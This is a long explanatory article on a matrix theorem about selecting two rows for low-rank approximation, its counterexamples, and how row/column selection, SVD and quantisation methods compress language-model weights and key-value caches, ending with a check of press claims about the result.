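The two volume rules fail for a different reason. Volume is the product of the two singular values, so a large first value can make up for a small second one, but only the smaller value determines the inverse norm. Here the pair with the long row has a larger volume (0.73 × 0.32) than two different short rows (0.50 × 0.37), although its inverse norm is also larger. Local search has the same problem. Even if it starts with two different short rows, it swaps in the long row because that increases the volume by 26 percent.

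The new algorithm merges the copies and ends with one row of each kind, with weights 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9. The long row has a ρ of 0.625 and the other two have 0.4 each so, by the three-row argument, the long row is the one to leave out. The final tests confirm that the two short rows are the best pair, at 2.68.

Sun arrived at this matrix by altering a worst-case matrix. In a worst case with groups of 1, 4 and 4 rows, every pair from different groups has an inverse norm of exactly 3, but the volume is 0.264 for pairs that include the single row and 0.167 for pairs from the two larger groups. A rule based on volume therefore selects a pair with the single row, which does no harm while all these pairs are equally good. But a moderate change in the proportions can raise the inverse norm above 3 for pairs with the single row and lower it below 3 for the others, while the pairs with the single row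 still have the larger volume.

The same construction works for every odd n from 9 up, with one long row and two equal groups. Adding a row of zeros gives examples for even n from 12 up. As n grows, the inverse norm of the pair that the five rules choose approaches

$$\frac{\sqrt{3+\sqrt5}}{2}\,\sqrt n \approx 1.144\,\sqrt n$$

while that of the best pair approaches √(n/2), or about 0.707√n. The ratio of the two tends to the golden ratio, about 1.618. With 4,096 rows, the five rules end up at 73.2, above the bound of 64, and the best pair has 45.3. The long row is not an extreme outlier even then, since its squared length is only about twice the average.

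The one exception is at large n, because the long row's advantage in volume shrinks as n grows and is less than 5 percent from n = 35. A local search that requires a 5 percent gain will then keep a good pair if it happens to start with one. It still fails from the usual starting point, the pair chosen by column-pivoted QR or LU.

The failure is modest when measured by approximation error. For a matrix rebuilt from two of its 4,096 rows, the five rules guarantee an error of at most 73.2σ3 on this example, and the new algorithm guarantees at most 45.3σ3.

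### How the rules do on other matrices

Sun ran two experiments. The first used 2,000 random matrices for each of several sizes from 8 to 1,024 rows. Like the counterexample, each matrix started with three groups of identical rows, but the proportions were random and so were the group sizes, some balanced and some very uneven. Sun shuffled the rows, changed some of their signs, added a little random noise and made the columns orthonormal again. For comparison, Sun found the best pair of rows by exhaustive search.

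At every size, each of the five rules exceeded √n on at least one of the 2,000 matrices. The new algorithm stayed below √n on all of them, and its result was usually close to that of the best pair. The published curves show only the worst result at each size, so they don't show how often the rules failed. The matrices were also close to the kind on which we would expect failures.

The second experiment tested how much noise the counterexample can withstand. Sun took the version with 512 rows and added noise at levels from 0.001 to 10, again with 2,000 matrices at each level. At level 1, the noise is about as large as the matrix entries. With little noise, the typical result for the five rules stayed near 1.144√n. As the noise increased, exact volume maximisation was the first to drop below √n, and the other four followed. From about level 1, where noise dominates, all the methods were well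 below √n.

So the failures require a particular structure that random data lack, though they can occur without exact ties or a perfectly arranged matrix. Damle's tests are consistent with this. Column-pivoted QR did well, despite its poor guarantee, on matrices with many more columns, including some in which a small group of rows was far more important than the rest. Someone who uses one of the standard rules on ordinary data will probably get a good block. For two columns, the new algorithm guarantees one, with very little extra computation once U is available.

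### The part played by AI

Sun developed the results with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model in the company's Antigravity software. After work on three columns produced the idea of eliminating rows, Sun directed the work on a short proof for two columns, then asked whether the proof could become an algorithm. Sun also initiated the search for counterexamples to the standard rules. Gemini helped program the experiments and draw the figures, and Sun wrote the paper and verified all the results. Google provided access to its models through a programme for scientists.

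This way of working was already common in the field by then. Colbrook and Stepaniants (2026), in *Numerical Linear Algebra, Explained*, report that people had submitted solutions to 131 of the 217 problems in a public collection that Sun also cites. Their paper presents twenty of these solutions, all generated with versions of ChatGPT, with computer-checked proofs. They argue that as AI makes proofs abundant, explaining them clearly becomes more important.

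## Shrinking neural networks with selected rows and columns

Most large language models are transformers, which are stacks of a few dozen similar layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and nearly all of its numbers are in a few large weight matrices. In the attention part, three matrices turn the vector for each token (a word or a piece of one) into a query, a key and a value. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to calculate how much weight to give each of their values. It does this in several parallel copies, called heads, and a fourth matrix combines the results. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. In Meta's Llama models, it has three matrices, called gate, up and down.

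A skeleton decomposition can replace any of these matrices. It could also replace the embedding table, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary. Compressing the table would save memory but slow down token lookup, which otherwise only requires reading one row. In *COMPOT*, Makhov, Shopkhoev and colleagues (2026) left the table uncompressed, as earlier work had.

The third target is the key-value cache, where a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it does not have to compute them again as it generates text. The cache consists of tables with one row per token, so it grows with the text. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training and allow minutes or hours for a single choice of rows, the cache requires choosing rows while the user waits.

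### Storage for one weight matrix

A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 entries. A skeleton decomposition of rank 512 consists of 512 columns, 512 rows and the middle factor G:

$$4096\cdot 512 + 512\cdot 4096 + 512^2 = 4{,}456{,}448$$

That is 27 percent of the original. A rank-k decomposition of an n by n matrix stores 2nk + k² numbers, which is less than n² only if k is below (√2 − 1)n, or about 0.414n. For this matrix, the decomposition saves storage only up to rank 1,696.

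Multiplying G into C in advance leaves two factors with 4,194,304 numbers in total, as many as an SVD of rank 512 needs, but the first factor no longer consists of actual columns. The SVD has the smallest possible error at every rank, so the skeleton decomposition offers no storage advantage for an ordinary dense weight matrix. It is attractive because the rows and columns it keeps are original weights, and because G is small and convenient to retrain.

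*Pivoting Factorization* (Zhao, Zhang and Cannistraci, 2025) gives a more compact format for a matrix whose rank is exactly k. It stores k chosen rows and, for each of the other rows, the k coefficients that rebuild it from the chosen ones. The chosen rows need no coefficients, so the format stores k² fewer numbers than the SVD.

| Format | Numbers at rank 512 | Share of the original | Saves storage up to rank |
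|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton, three factors | 4,456,448 | 26.6% | 1,696 |
| SVD, or skeleton with G multiplied in | 4,194,304 | 25.0% | 2,047 |
| Chosen rows and coefficients | 3,932,160 | 23.4% | almost any |

The last format also needs a list of which 512 rows it contains, but that takes up very little space.

### Why fewer multiplications may not save time

The same counts apply to multiplications, provided the software multiplies the input by R, then by G, then by C. This takes 4.46 million multiplications instead of 16.8 million, which on paper is 3.8 times faster. If the software multiplies C, G and R together first, it gets back a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which takes as many multiplications to apply as the original.

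Whether the model runs faster depends on whether the processor spends more time on arithmetic or on waiting for data. When a model generates text for one user, it uses every weight once per token, and fetching the weights from memory usually takes longer than the arithmetic. *HARP* (Zagitov, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) names these transfers as the main cause of delay. The number of bytes then matters most, so a method that stores each weight in fewer bits can speed up the model without removing any multiplications.

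When a model reads a long prompt or serves many users at once, it uses each weight it fetches for many tokens. Arithmetic then takes up a larger share of the time, so reducing the number of multiplications speeds the model up more.

Several things can offset the gain. The processor has to start three multiplications instead of one and pass intermediate results between them. Graphics processors are also fastest on large, regular blocks of numbers, so reading scattered rows slows them down. The rest of the model still runs at its old speed. If the replaced matrices account for a fifth of the running time, eliminating that time entirely would make the whole model only 1.25 times as fast.

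### CURing: replacing weight matrices

*CURing Large Models* (Park and Moon, 2025) applies the skeleton decomposition to the weights of Llama 3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The method replaces the query, key and gate matrices in some layers.

To choose the layers, Park and Moon ran 128 text samples through the model and measured how much each layer changed the direction of the vectors passing through it. They compressed the layers that changed it least, but never the first or last layer.

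Within a layer, the method scores every weight by multiplying its absolute value by the size of the input it receives on the sample texts. The scores form a table the same size as the weight matrix. The method computes the table's singular vectors and uses them to choose 256 rows and 256 columns with DEIM, the rule that amounts to LU with partial pivoting. It then takes those rows and columns from the weight matrix itself and computes the closest-fit G, as Sorensen and Embree do.

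At rank 256, the three matrices in a layer shrink from about 80 million parameters to 8 million. But the other matrices and most of the layers stay unchanged, so compressing ten layers reduces the whole model by only 9 percent, from 8.03 to 7.32 billion parameters.

Compressing the model took 129 seconds on one Nvidia H100 processor. A competing method, SliceGPT, took about 44 minutes on a model of similar size. Park and Moon describe their method as over 20 times faster than earlier ones, referring to compression time rather than the speed of the compressed model.

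Accuracy fell moderately on multiple-choice tests, from 67.3 to 64.9 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 82.1 to 75.8 percent on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text, worsened more, rising from 23.8 to 77.3 on web texts from the C4 collection.

Park and Moon then retrained the model on C4 to imitate the original, changing only the G factors. The perplexity on C4 fell to 17.6, lower than before compression. On WikiText2, a set of Wikipedia articles, it fell to 98, compared with 566 for the original model. The retraining probably adapted the model to short passages like those in the tests, which had at most 128 tokens. The original's score of 566 is also extraordinarily high for Llama 3.1-8B on Wikipedia text, so these results don't show that compression improved the model.

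The choice of rows and columns made surprisingly little difference to the approximation error. For layer 25, the first layer the method compresses, the Frobenius norms of the three weight matrices add up to 210.3. The errors add up to 140.9 with the chosen rows and columns, and to 143.2 with random ones. Rank 256 is evidently too low to capture these matrices, whichever rows and columns are used. The model probably still works largely because of which layers were compressed. The small differences in error still mattered for the model's performance, as random selection did worst overall on the language tests.

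Park and Moon quote Sorensen and Embree's error bound, which multiplies σ(k+1) by the sum of two inverse norms. The inverse norms belong to the singular vectors of the weight matrix, while CURing selects rows and columns with the singular vectors of the score table. The bound still holds for whatever rows and columns the method selects, but the known limits on DEIM's inverse norms no longer apply. Those limits would not help much anyway. For 4,096 rows and rank 256, the one that Park and Moon quote is

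$$\sqrt{\frac{4096\cdot 256}{3}}\;2^{256} \approx 7\times 10^{79}$$

Replacing the matrix with zeros gives an error of σ1, so this guarantee would be informative only if σ1 were more than 10⁷⁹ times σ257. The evidence that CURing works therefore comes from its test results.

*Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a theoretical paper on reducing the number of neurons in a layer, does use a worst-case guarantee. The proof uses the block of largest volume, which keeps the coefficients small and so limits the size of the new weights. Finding that block is impractical, so the paper's time measurements are for a different procedure.

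### Matrices that already have low rank

Some of the matrices in a transformer have low rank by design and can be rebuilt exactly from a few of their rows or columns. For a single attention head, the query and key matrices might each have 4,096 rows and 128 columns. The comparison of queries with keys depends only on the product of one matrix with the transpose of the other, which is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of rank at most 128.

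*Accelerating Attention with Basis Decomposition* (Zhao, 2025) stores 128 columns of this product and the coefficients needed to rebuild the others. Part of the coefficient matrix is the identity, which needs neither storage nor multiplication. The product of the value and output matrices allows the same saving. The share saved equals the width of a head divided by the width of the model, which is only 3 percent in this example. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a model with 16 billion parameters and a different attention design, the weights involved shrank by 25 percent and computing the keys and values became 34 percent faster. Preparing the model took four seconds and required no retraining.

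Zhao's method tries only two sets of columns, the first ones and the last ones, and keeps whichever set rebuilds the product with the smaller error. Zhao argues that careful selection is usually unnecessary because training involves so much randomness that any set of columns of the right size is linearly independent with probability 1. Neighbouring columns are also faster to read from memory than scattered ones.

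That probability argument rules out columns that are exactly dependent, but not nearly dependent ones, which magnify rounding errors. In Zhao's test, these errors raised perplexity by only 0.02 percent with 16-bit numbers and 0.0004 percent with 32-bit numbers. The simple choice therefore worked well on this model, but the argument does not guarantee that it will work well on others.

Zhao and two co-authors had earlier used the more careful choice in *Pivoting Factorization*, whose compact format selects its rows with column-pivoted QR or LU. The format exactly rebuilds a matrix that another method has already reduced to low rank, so it adds no error but does not undo the loss from that reduction. When the rank is half the matrix's width, the format needs 24.2 percent less memory than the two SVD factors and runs 24.6 percent faster. Both figures are close to the 25 percent expected from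 the arithmetic.

### Dropping stored keys and values

The key-value cache can take up as much memory as the model. For Llama 3.1-8B and a text of 128,000 tokens, it needs 15.6 gigabytes. Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Value-Guided KV Compression for LLMs via Approximated CUR Decomposition*, reduce it with a method called CurDKV. (The first author is Ayan Sengupta of the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, not the Richik Sengupta who worked on the theorem.)

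Earlier methods, such as SnapKV, keep the tokens that receive the most attention. CurDKV instead uses the keys and values themselves. It is meant to rank tokens by leverage score, the squared length of a token's row in the matrix U of left singular vectors. Tokens with the longest rows matter most for rebuilding the table.

Computing U for every table would take too long, so CurDKV instead multiplies each table of keys or values by a random matrix with 20 columns and uses the squared lengths of the resulting rows as scores. It then multiplies each token's key score by its value score and keeps the tokens with the highest products, along with the first four tokens of the text, which tend to attract a lot of attention whatever they are. The method requires no retraining.

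Because random projections of this kind roughly preserve the length of a row, the shortcut gives scores close to the squared lengths of the keys and values. These can differ greatly from the leverage scores. The skeleton method also rebuilds the other rows from the selected ones, but CurDKV skips this step, so the model loses the remaining tokens.

The authors tested the method on LongBench, a set of 16 tasks with long texts, and on eight tasks from the Ruler benchmark in which the model has to find particular facts in a long text. These are the average scores for Llama 3.1-8B:

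| Share of the cache removed | LongBench, CurDKV | LongBench, SnapKV | Ruler, CurDKV | Ruler, SnapKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 45.7 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 30% | 48.9 | 45.3 | 98.7 | 80.4 |
| 90% | 35.7 | 33.7 | 34.7 | 22.0 |

With 30 percent of the cache removed, CurDKV scores higher on LongBench than the full cache, but most of the gain comes from one task. On TREC, which asks the model to classify questions, the score rises from 29.5 to 67.0. Without that task, CurDKV averages 47.7 and the full cache 46.7, so light compression seems to do little harm. With 90 percent removed, the model fails to find most of the facts in the Ruler tasks. Results were weaker with a second model, Mistral-7B. With 90 percent of its cache removed, CurDKV averaged 29.1 on LongBench and SnapKV 32.6.

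For a text of 128,000 tokens, removing 80 percent of the cache shrank it to under 3 gigabytes. The time to generate the answer fell from 10 seconds to under 6. But scoring the tokens lengthened the initial reading of the text from about 10 seconds to 14 or 15, so the total time hardly changed. The method saves time only if the answer is long enough, or if the model answers several questions about the same text.

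The paper gives an error bound for the attention output, but it does not involve inverse norms and is too weak to guide the selection. For n tokens with a table of values V, of which the method keeps V′, the bound is

$$\sqrt n\,\|V-V'\|_F + 2\sqrt n\,\|V'\|_F$$

By the triangle inequality, this is at least √n times the Frobenius norm of V. Replacing the whole attention output with zeros would cause an error no larger than that.

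Better guarantees that hold for every input may not exist. *The risk of KV cache compression* (2026) cites earlier proofs that compression must fail on some specially constructed inputs when attention can focus sharply on individual tokens. Strong guarantees are possible when attention is less sharp or the cache has extra structure.

Later work on this kind of scoring is mixed. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) uses a method called Compactor, which combines approximate leverage scores with a score based on attention. *KV²* (2026) describes a two-stage method and compares several rules for choosing tokens in the first stage. At the strongest compression, CurDKV's rule did worse than a random choice. The paper suggests that the rule follows a fixed pattern instead of adapting to the content, which is an odd explanation because the scores are computed from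 the keys and values. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about relying on the rule when very few tokens remain.

### Sparse dictionaries: COMPOT

Compression with singular values is the most direct competitor to the skeleton decomposition. Recent versions run sample texts through the model and minimise the error in each layer's output, rather than simply the error in the weights, so errors in directions that the inputs rarely use count for less.

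COMPOT, from the Russian company MWS AI and ITMO University, starts from the same idea but relaxes the low-rank format. An SVD of rank k builds every column of the weight matrix from the same k directions. COMPOT uses a larger set of directions, called a dictionary, and lets each column use a different half of it. To shrink a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by 20 percent, COMPOT uses a dictionary of about 2,100 directions, and each column uses about 1,050 of them. An SVD of the same size would have 1,638 directions, and every column would use all of them.

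The dictionary has orthonormal columns, which makes it easy to compute. The method keeps the largest coefficients in each column and sets the others to zero, then finds the best dictionary for those coefficients with one SVD, and repeats these two steps 20 times. The method needs sample texts but no retraining.

When COMPOT removed 20 percent of the weights from each compressed matrix of Llama 3-8B, the model's average score on eight tests fell from 70.4 to 64.5 percent. With SVD-LLM, a leading method based on singular values, it fell to 54.1 percent. COMPOT can also remove more weights from some matrices than from others, which raised the score to 65.3 percent.

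COMPOT's lead over newer SVD methods is less certain. On the same model, SVD-LLM V2 has a published perplexity of 8.01, better than COMPOT's 8.64. No ready-made version of SVD-LLM V2 was available, so Makhov and colleagues implemented it themselves and got 48.80.

Average scores on easy tests also hide large losses on harder ones. Another model, Qwen3-8B, solved 52.5 percent of a set of difficult mathematics problems before compression. It solved 12.8 percent after COMPOT compressed it by 20 percent, and 1.1 percent after SVD-LLM compressed it by the same amount.

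For the speed test, Makhov and colleagues compressed only the up and gate matrices of Llama 3-8B, removing 60 percent of their storage, or about 28 percent of the whole model's. If running time were proportional to storage, the model would process 39 percent more tokens per second. The measured gain averaged 21 percent and ranged from 14 to 37 percent, depending on the length of the prompt and the number of users. Even this gain required special software for matrices with many zeros.

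### Fewer bits per weight: HARP

Quantisation keeps all the weights but stores each with less precision, typically in 4 bits instead of 16. It works less well on matrices where a few entries are much larger than the rest, because the small set of available values has to cover the whole range.

A common remedy is to rotate the matrix before rounding, by multiplying it on both sides by square matrices with orthonormal columns. This spreads the large entries over many positions. The model reverses the rotation when it runs, so the rotation alone doesn't change the output. Earlier methods, such as QuIP#, use a fixed rotation with random signs. HARP, from the Russian groups MIRAI and BRAIn Lab and from Innopolis University, learns a separate rotation for each layer from sample data. It builds each rotation from small blocks, so applying it takes few multiplications.

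The results for Llama 2 7B allow a rough comparison with factorisation, since both papers measured perplexity on WikiText2. The starting perplexities differ because Zagitov and colleagues gave the model longer passages.

| Method | Storage removed from the compressed weights | Perplexity before and after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobi-SVD | 20% | 5.49 → 9.39 | 71% |
| COMPOT | 20% | 5.49 → 6.22 | 13% |
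| COMPOT | 40% | 5.49 → 8.91 | 62% |
| HARP, 4 bits | 74% | 5.12 → 5.22 | 2% |
| HARP, 3 bits | 81% | 5.12 → 5.51 | 8% |
| HARP, 2 bits | 87% | 5.12 → 7.23 | 41% |

Dobi-SVD is another method based on singular values, tested here without an additional quantisation step. Quantisation works far better. HARP removes 74 percent of the storage with less damage than COMPOT causes by removing 20 percent.

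It also gives the larger measured gain in speed. On an Nvidia RTX 5080 graphics card, the 2-bit version of Llama 2 7B generated 128 tokens per second, compared with 61 for the 16-bit original. The rotations add multiplications, but the card reads far fewer bytes from memory. QuIP#'s fixed rotation was faster, at 142 tokens per second, but less accurate. Llama 2 13B did not fit in the card's memory at 16 bits, but at 2 bits it generated 84 tokens per second.

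Preparing HARP's learned rotations for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 took between 31 and 80 hours of processor time, compared with about 6 for the fixed rotation. *SigmaScale* (2026), which describes another SVD-based method, points out that low-rank factorisation, unlike quantisation, doesn't need special hardware support, which is an advantage on devices that lack it.

Another option is to combine the two approaches by factorising a matrix and then rounding the factors. Makhov and colleagues did this with the first Llama 7B model, using GPTQ, an established quantisation method. When both compressed models had 2.8 gigabytes of weights, GPTQ alone at 3 bits gave a perplexity of 16.28, and COMPOT followed by GPTQ at 4 bits gave 9.62, compared with 5.67 for the uncompressed model. But GPTQ is a weak baseline at 3 bits. HARP raised the perplexity of the similar Llama 2 7B by only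 8 percent at nearly the same number of bits per weight, while COMPOT with GPTQ raised that of the first Llama 7B by 70 percent.

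## What the theorem guarantees for a neural network

None of the compression methods in the previous section relies on the theorem of Sengupta and Pautov, but one can apply it to any weight matrix because it holds for every real matrix with two orthonormal columns. For a weight matrix A with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, those two columns are the first two left singular vectors of A, which form the matrix U. The resulting approximation has rank 2, whatever the size of A.

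### Two rows out of 4,096

The version with the best guarantee stores two rows of A and, for each of the 4,096 rows, two coefficients for rebuilding that row from the stored ones. This takes 16,384 numbers instead of 16,777,216, or about 0.1 percent as many. A skeleton decomposition with two rows, two columns and a 2 by 2 middle factor takes only four more numbers.

With suitable rows, the error is at most 64σ3. The older bound, from the block of largest volume, was 90.5σ3. For n rows, the ratio of the old bound to the new one is

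$$\frac{\sqrt{2n-3}}{\sqrt n} = \sqrt{2-\frac3n}$$

which is always less than √2. The theorem therefore lowers the guaranteed error by less than 30 percent, however large the matrix.

Whether 64σ3 is a small error depends on the matrix. Replacing A with zeros takes no storage and gives an error of σ1. The theorem guarantees a smaller error only if σ3 is less than 1/64 of σ1, or about 1.6 percent. With the older bound, σ3 had to be below 1.1 percent of σ1. So only matrices with σ3 between about 1.1 and 1.6 percent of σ1 gain an informative guarantee from the new theorem.

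### How large the third singular value is

A quick test of whether a matrix can meet the 1.6 percent limit is its *stable rank*, which must be below 3. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. If 64σ3 is less than σ1, each of the 4,094 singular values from σ3 onwards has a square below σ1²/4,096, so these squares add up to less than σ1². The first two squares add at most 2σ1², so the total is less than 3σ1². The same argument gives a bound of 3 for every n.

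A matrix of random numbers is far from this. If it has 4,096 rows and columns, its stable rank is about 1,024 and σ3 is within about 1 percent of σ1, so the theorem's error bound is more than 60 times the error from replacing the matrix with zeros. Choosing better rows could not make the approximation accurate, because even the SVD, stopped after two terms, captures only about 0.2 percent of the sum of squares.

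In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the singular values of weight matrices in Llama-3.1-8B and two smaller language models with the pattern expected from random matrices. The attention-output matrices, which combine the results of the attention heads, stayed close to that pattern. The query matrices had larger outliers, with a few singular values well above the random range.

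Other measurements make rank 2 look more plausible. *Metis* (2025), a paper on training models with 4-bit numbers, shows key and feed-forward matrices from Llama-3 8B in which a few singular values carry most of the energy (the sum of their squares). *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) found stable ranks far below the matrix dimension in the language models Phi-2 and GPT-J. But "a few" may be more than two, and a stable rank of 30 would still be ten times too high, even though it is far below a dimension of 4,096.

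*Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) examined the product of the query and key matrices for each attention head in five models. In the three with heads of width 128, the median head needed 66 to 75 singular values to reach 90 percent of the energy.

If a head needs 66 singular values to hold 90 percent of the energy, its first 65 hold less than 90 percent, so the other 63 hold more than 10 percent. The largest of those 63 holds at least 0.16 percent, and σ3 is at least as large. Since σ1 holds less than 80 percent, σ3 is more than 4.4 percent of σ1. With 4,096 rows, the theorem's error bound is therefore at least 2.8 times σ1, even if the energy is as concentrated in the largest singular values as the published figure allows.

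*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) reports a similarly slow decay for whole attention matrices. In a 12-layer model, capturing 99 percent of each matrix's energy took about 590 singular values at the start of training and still took 550 to 575 at the end.

A low stable rank doesn't make a matrix safe to compress, either. Suppose σ1 is 80 and the other 4,095 singular values are all 1. The new theorem helps here because it lowers the error bound from 90.5 to 64, while replacing the matrix with zeros gives an error of 80. The stable rank is only 1.6, but a rank-2 approximation discards 4,094 equally strong directions, which hold 39 percent of the energy.

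In *Spectral Weight Decay*, Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) avoid stable rank for this reason. They use *effective rank*, which is e raised to the entropy of the singular values after each is divided by their sum. It is 1 if only one singular value is nonzero and n if all n are equal. For the matrix with σ1 = 80, it is about 3,840. In a language model they trained, cutting the matrices to their effective rank preserved quality, but going lower harmed it sharply. At rank 3,840, two factors would take almost twice as much storage as the original matrix.

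### From a matrix error to a wrong answer

A small matrix error doesn't translate directly into a small error in a layer's output. The spectral norm measures the error's effect on the worst possible input, but the actual effect depends on the inputs the layer receives.

*ASVD* (2023), an early paper on compressing language models with singular values, found that a fairly small change in the weights could cause a huge change in a layer's output because some inputs are so large. The output can also change less than the size of the weight error suggests. *Lillama* (2024) measured much lower stable ranks for layer activations, the vectors that pass between layers, than for the weights, so errors in many directions do little harm.

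Rank 2 would still be far too low if one applied the theorem to a table of a layer's outputs on sample texts instead of to the layer's weights. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) found that in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the effective rank was about 60 percent of the full dimension for the attention outputs and about 90 percent for the feed-forward outputs.

The same relative error can also matter much more in one layer than in another. *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (2026) lists the largest singular value, σ1, of the combined query-key product in each layer of several models. σ1 ranges from 2.4 to 46.8 in Mistral-7B and from 134 to 464 in Llama-2-13B. An error of 1 percent of σ1 is 0.024 in the Mistral-7B layer with the smallest σ1 and 4.64 in the Llama-2-13B layer with the largest, before multiplying by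 the lengths of the vectors involved. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the final scores, so an error of 1 in the difference between two tokens' scores changes the ratio of their weights by a factor of 2.7.

Errors then pass through the rest of the network, and the theorem gives no limit on how much each later layer can enlarge them. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so an error in the first goes through 31 more. If each could enlarge the error by 10 percent, it could end up about 19 times as large, and if each could double it, about two billion times as large. Errors in a real network seldom grow this way at every layer, but a worst-case guarantee for the whole model has to allow for it and add the new errors from every other compressed layer.

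Users care whether the network's answers are still right. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) studied networks that had learned to carry out algorithms. Cutting the weight matrices to rank 50 kept about 88 percent of their energy, yet the networks did no better than chance. Accuracy began to recover only at ranks of about 80 to 100.

Staats and colleagues tested the connection by removing a tenth of the singular values at a time from every matrix of a given type in the language model Pythia. The model was least sensitive to removals from the attention-output matrices, which are the closest to random and therefore the hardest to approximate at low rank.

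In the up and down matrices, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values did more harm than removing a tenth from the middle, even though removing the smallest tenth changes a matrix less as measured by the spectral norm. With the older language model BERT, removing the smallest singular values before fine-tuning on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions made little difference to the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it severely. A bound that uses only singular values cannot distinguish between these cases, so someone has to run the compressed model to measure its accuracy.

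### What a proof for every rank would add

If the GTZ conjecture is true for every number of columns, the gain would be much larger at higher ranks. At rank 128, the factor in front of σ129 would fall from 713 to 64. A skeleton decomposition of that rank stores 6.3 percent as many numbers as the original 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

The conjectured bound would help most with matrices whose singular values fall quickly. If σ129 is 1 percent of σ1, the old bound is about 7σ1 and the conjectured bound is 0.64σ1, where σ1 is the error from replacing the matrix with zeros. For a matrix close to random, σ129 is still about 91 percent of σ1. The conjectured bound is then 58σ1, which is far below the old 649σ1 but still too large to be useful.

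Actual errors are usually much smaller than such bounds. This bound multiplies two worst cases that rarely occur together. In the first, the matrix U has no good block. The second involves the remainder F, the part of A that the first 128 terms of the SVD leave out. Choosing rows adds error only through the entries of F in those rows, but the bound covers the case where 128 rows of F stretch a vector as much as all 4,096 together. In a random matrix, 128 rows stretch it at most about 65 percent as much, which lowers the factor from 64 to about 41. Most matrices also have better blocks than the worst case, which lowers the factor further.

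Measured errors are lower still. In Park and Moon's test at rank 256, the errors added up to about two thirds of the matrices' norms, though the comparison is loose because they used the Frobenius norm. That is a large error for a model, but it is smaller than the error from replacing the matrices with zeros. A guarantee of 58σ1 would have allowed almost any error.

### Testing the press claims

The theorem does cover tables with any number of rows, as reported, but the reports left out that the number of columns stays at two. The number of columns matters more for a neural network because it limits the guarantee to rank 2.

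Sengupta and Pautov's paper contains no algorithm, no experiment on a network and no measurement of speed, so calling the result a method for speeding up networks overstates it. In the page title of its longer article, Izvestia credits Russian scientists with speeding up the training of AI, but the paper doesn't cover training.

More fundamentally, the theorem cannot directly make a network faster, because a rank-2 approximation has the same size and needs the same number of multiplications whichever two rows it uses. Any saving comes from the low-rank format, which people were using long before 2026. A better choice of rows can only reduce the error. That could allow a lower rank at the same quality, but nobody has shown this for the new theorem.

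Even at practical ranks, the saving in time can be tiny. Andriianov and colleagues compressed a 500-million-parameter model, trained in the usual way, as far as they could while keeping its loss within 4 percent of the best uncompressed model's. It became 1.14 times smaller and ran 1.01 times as fast. They then changed the training to push small singular values towards zero. With the same limit on the loss, the model became 1.89 times smaller and 1.18 times as fast, measured with 256 inputs at once. The larger gain came from training the matrices to have lower effective rank, not from a better way of choosing rows.

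The theorem doesn't support "without loss of quality" either. The reconstruction is exact only if the matrix has rank 2 or less (σ3 = 0). Otherwise there is some error, and the theorem only limits its size. The Pskov agency's softer claim, "without substantial" loss, would have to be tested on a real model.

A second item from the Pskov Information Agency, also based on Izvestia, described assistants that could answer questions, translate texts and suggest recipes on a phone without an internet connection. The phone would store a simplified framework of a network that runs in the cloud. Compression makes such assistants possible, and quantisation already works well for this. But a rank-2 framework would keep about a thousandth of each large weight matrix, and there is no reason to expect such a model to be able to translate texts.

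The same item suggested that streaming services could recommend films and music using a small set of user profiles. Of the proposed applications, this is the closest to the mathematics, and it resembles the shop's table of customers. With rank 2, each person's taste would be a combination of two real users' profiles. For a service with a million users, the theorem limits the error to 1,000σ3. That limit is smaller than the error from a table of zeros only if the third singular value is less than a thousandth of the first, and tastes in films are probably too varied for that.

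AIRI does not appear to have published a later experiment that applies the theorem to a neural network.

### The case for the result

Pautov's remark about mathematical guarantees for developers is easier to defend than the headlines. Tests measure a compressed model only on the examples they include, and good average scores can hide large losses on harder tasks, as happened with COMPOT. A theorem covers every matrix, including ones that nobody has tried. But this theorem limits only the error in a rank-2 approximation, while Pautov was talking about shrinking large models without a sharp drop in quality. Guaranteeing that would require a proof for higher ranks, matrices with quickly falling singular values, and some control over how errors spread through the layers.

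The result is more valuable as mathematics, because it completely settles the two-column case of a conjecture that had been open since the 1990s. Some matrices reach √n exactly, so the worst-case value t(2, n) in the 1995 and 1997 error bounds is now known to be √n for every n ≥ 3. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this makes the 1995 bound 257σ3, compared with 363σ3 using the largest-volume bound on t(2, n) and 335σ3 using the averaging bound. Because the value of t(2, n) is exact, any further improvement has to come from a different way of building the approximation or bounding its error.

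Other mathematicians quickly built on the result. Nesterenko called the new proof "elegant" and added the equality criterion and the bound for complex matrices within the month. Sun's algorithm came seven months after the original paper. Anyone who needs two well-conditioned rows from a very long table can now find them with little computation and the best possible worst-case guarantee. The mathematics supports this use, though it is more modest than making chatbots faster.
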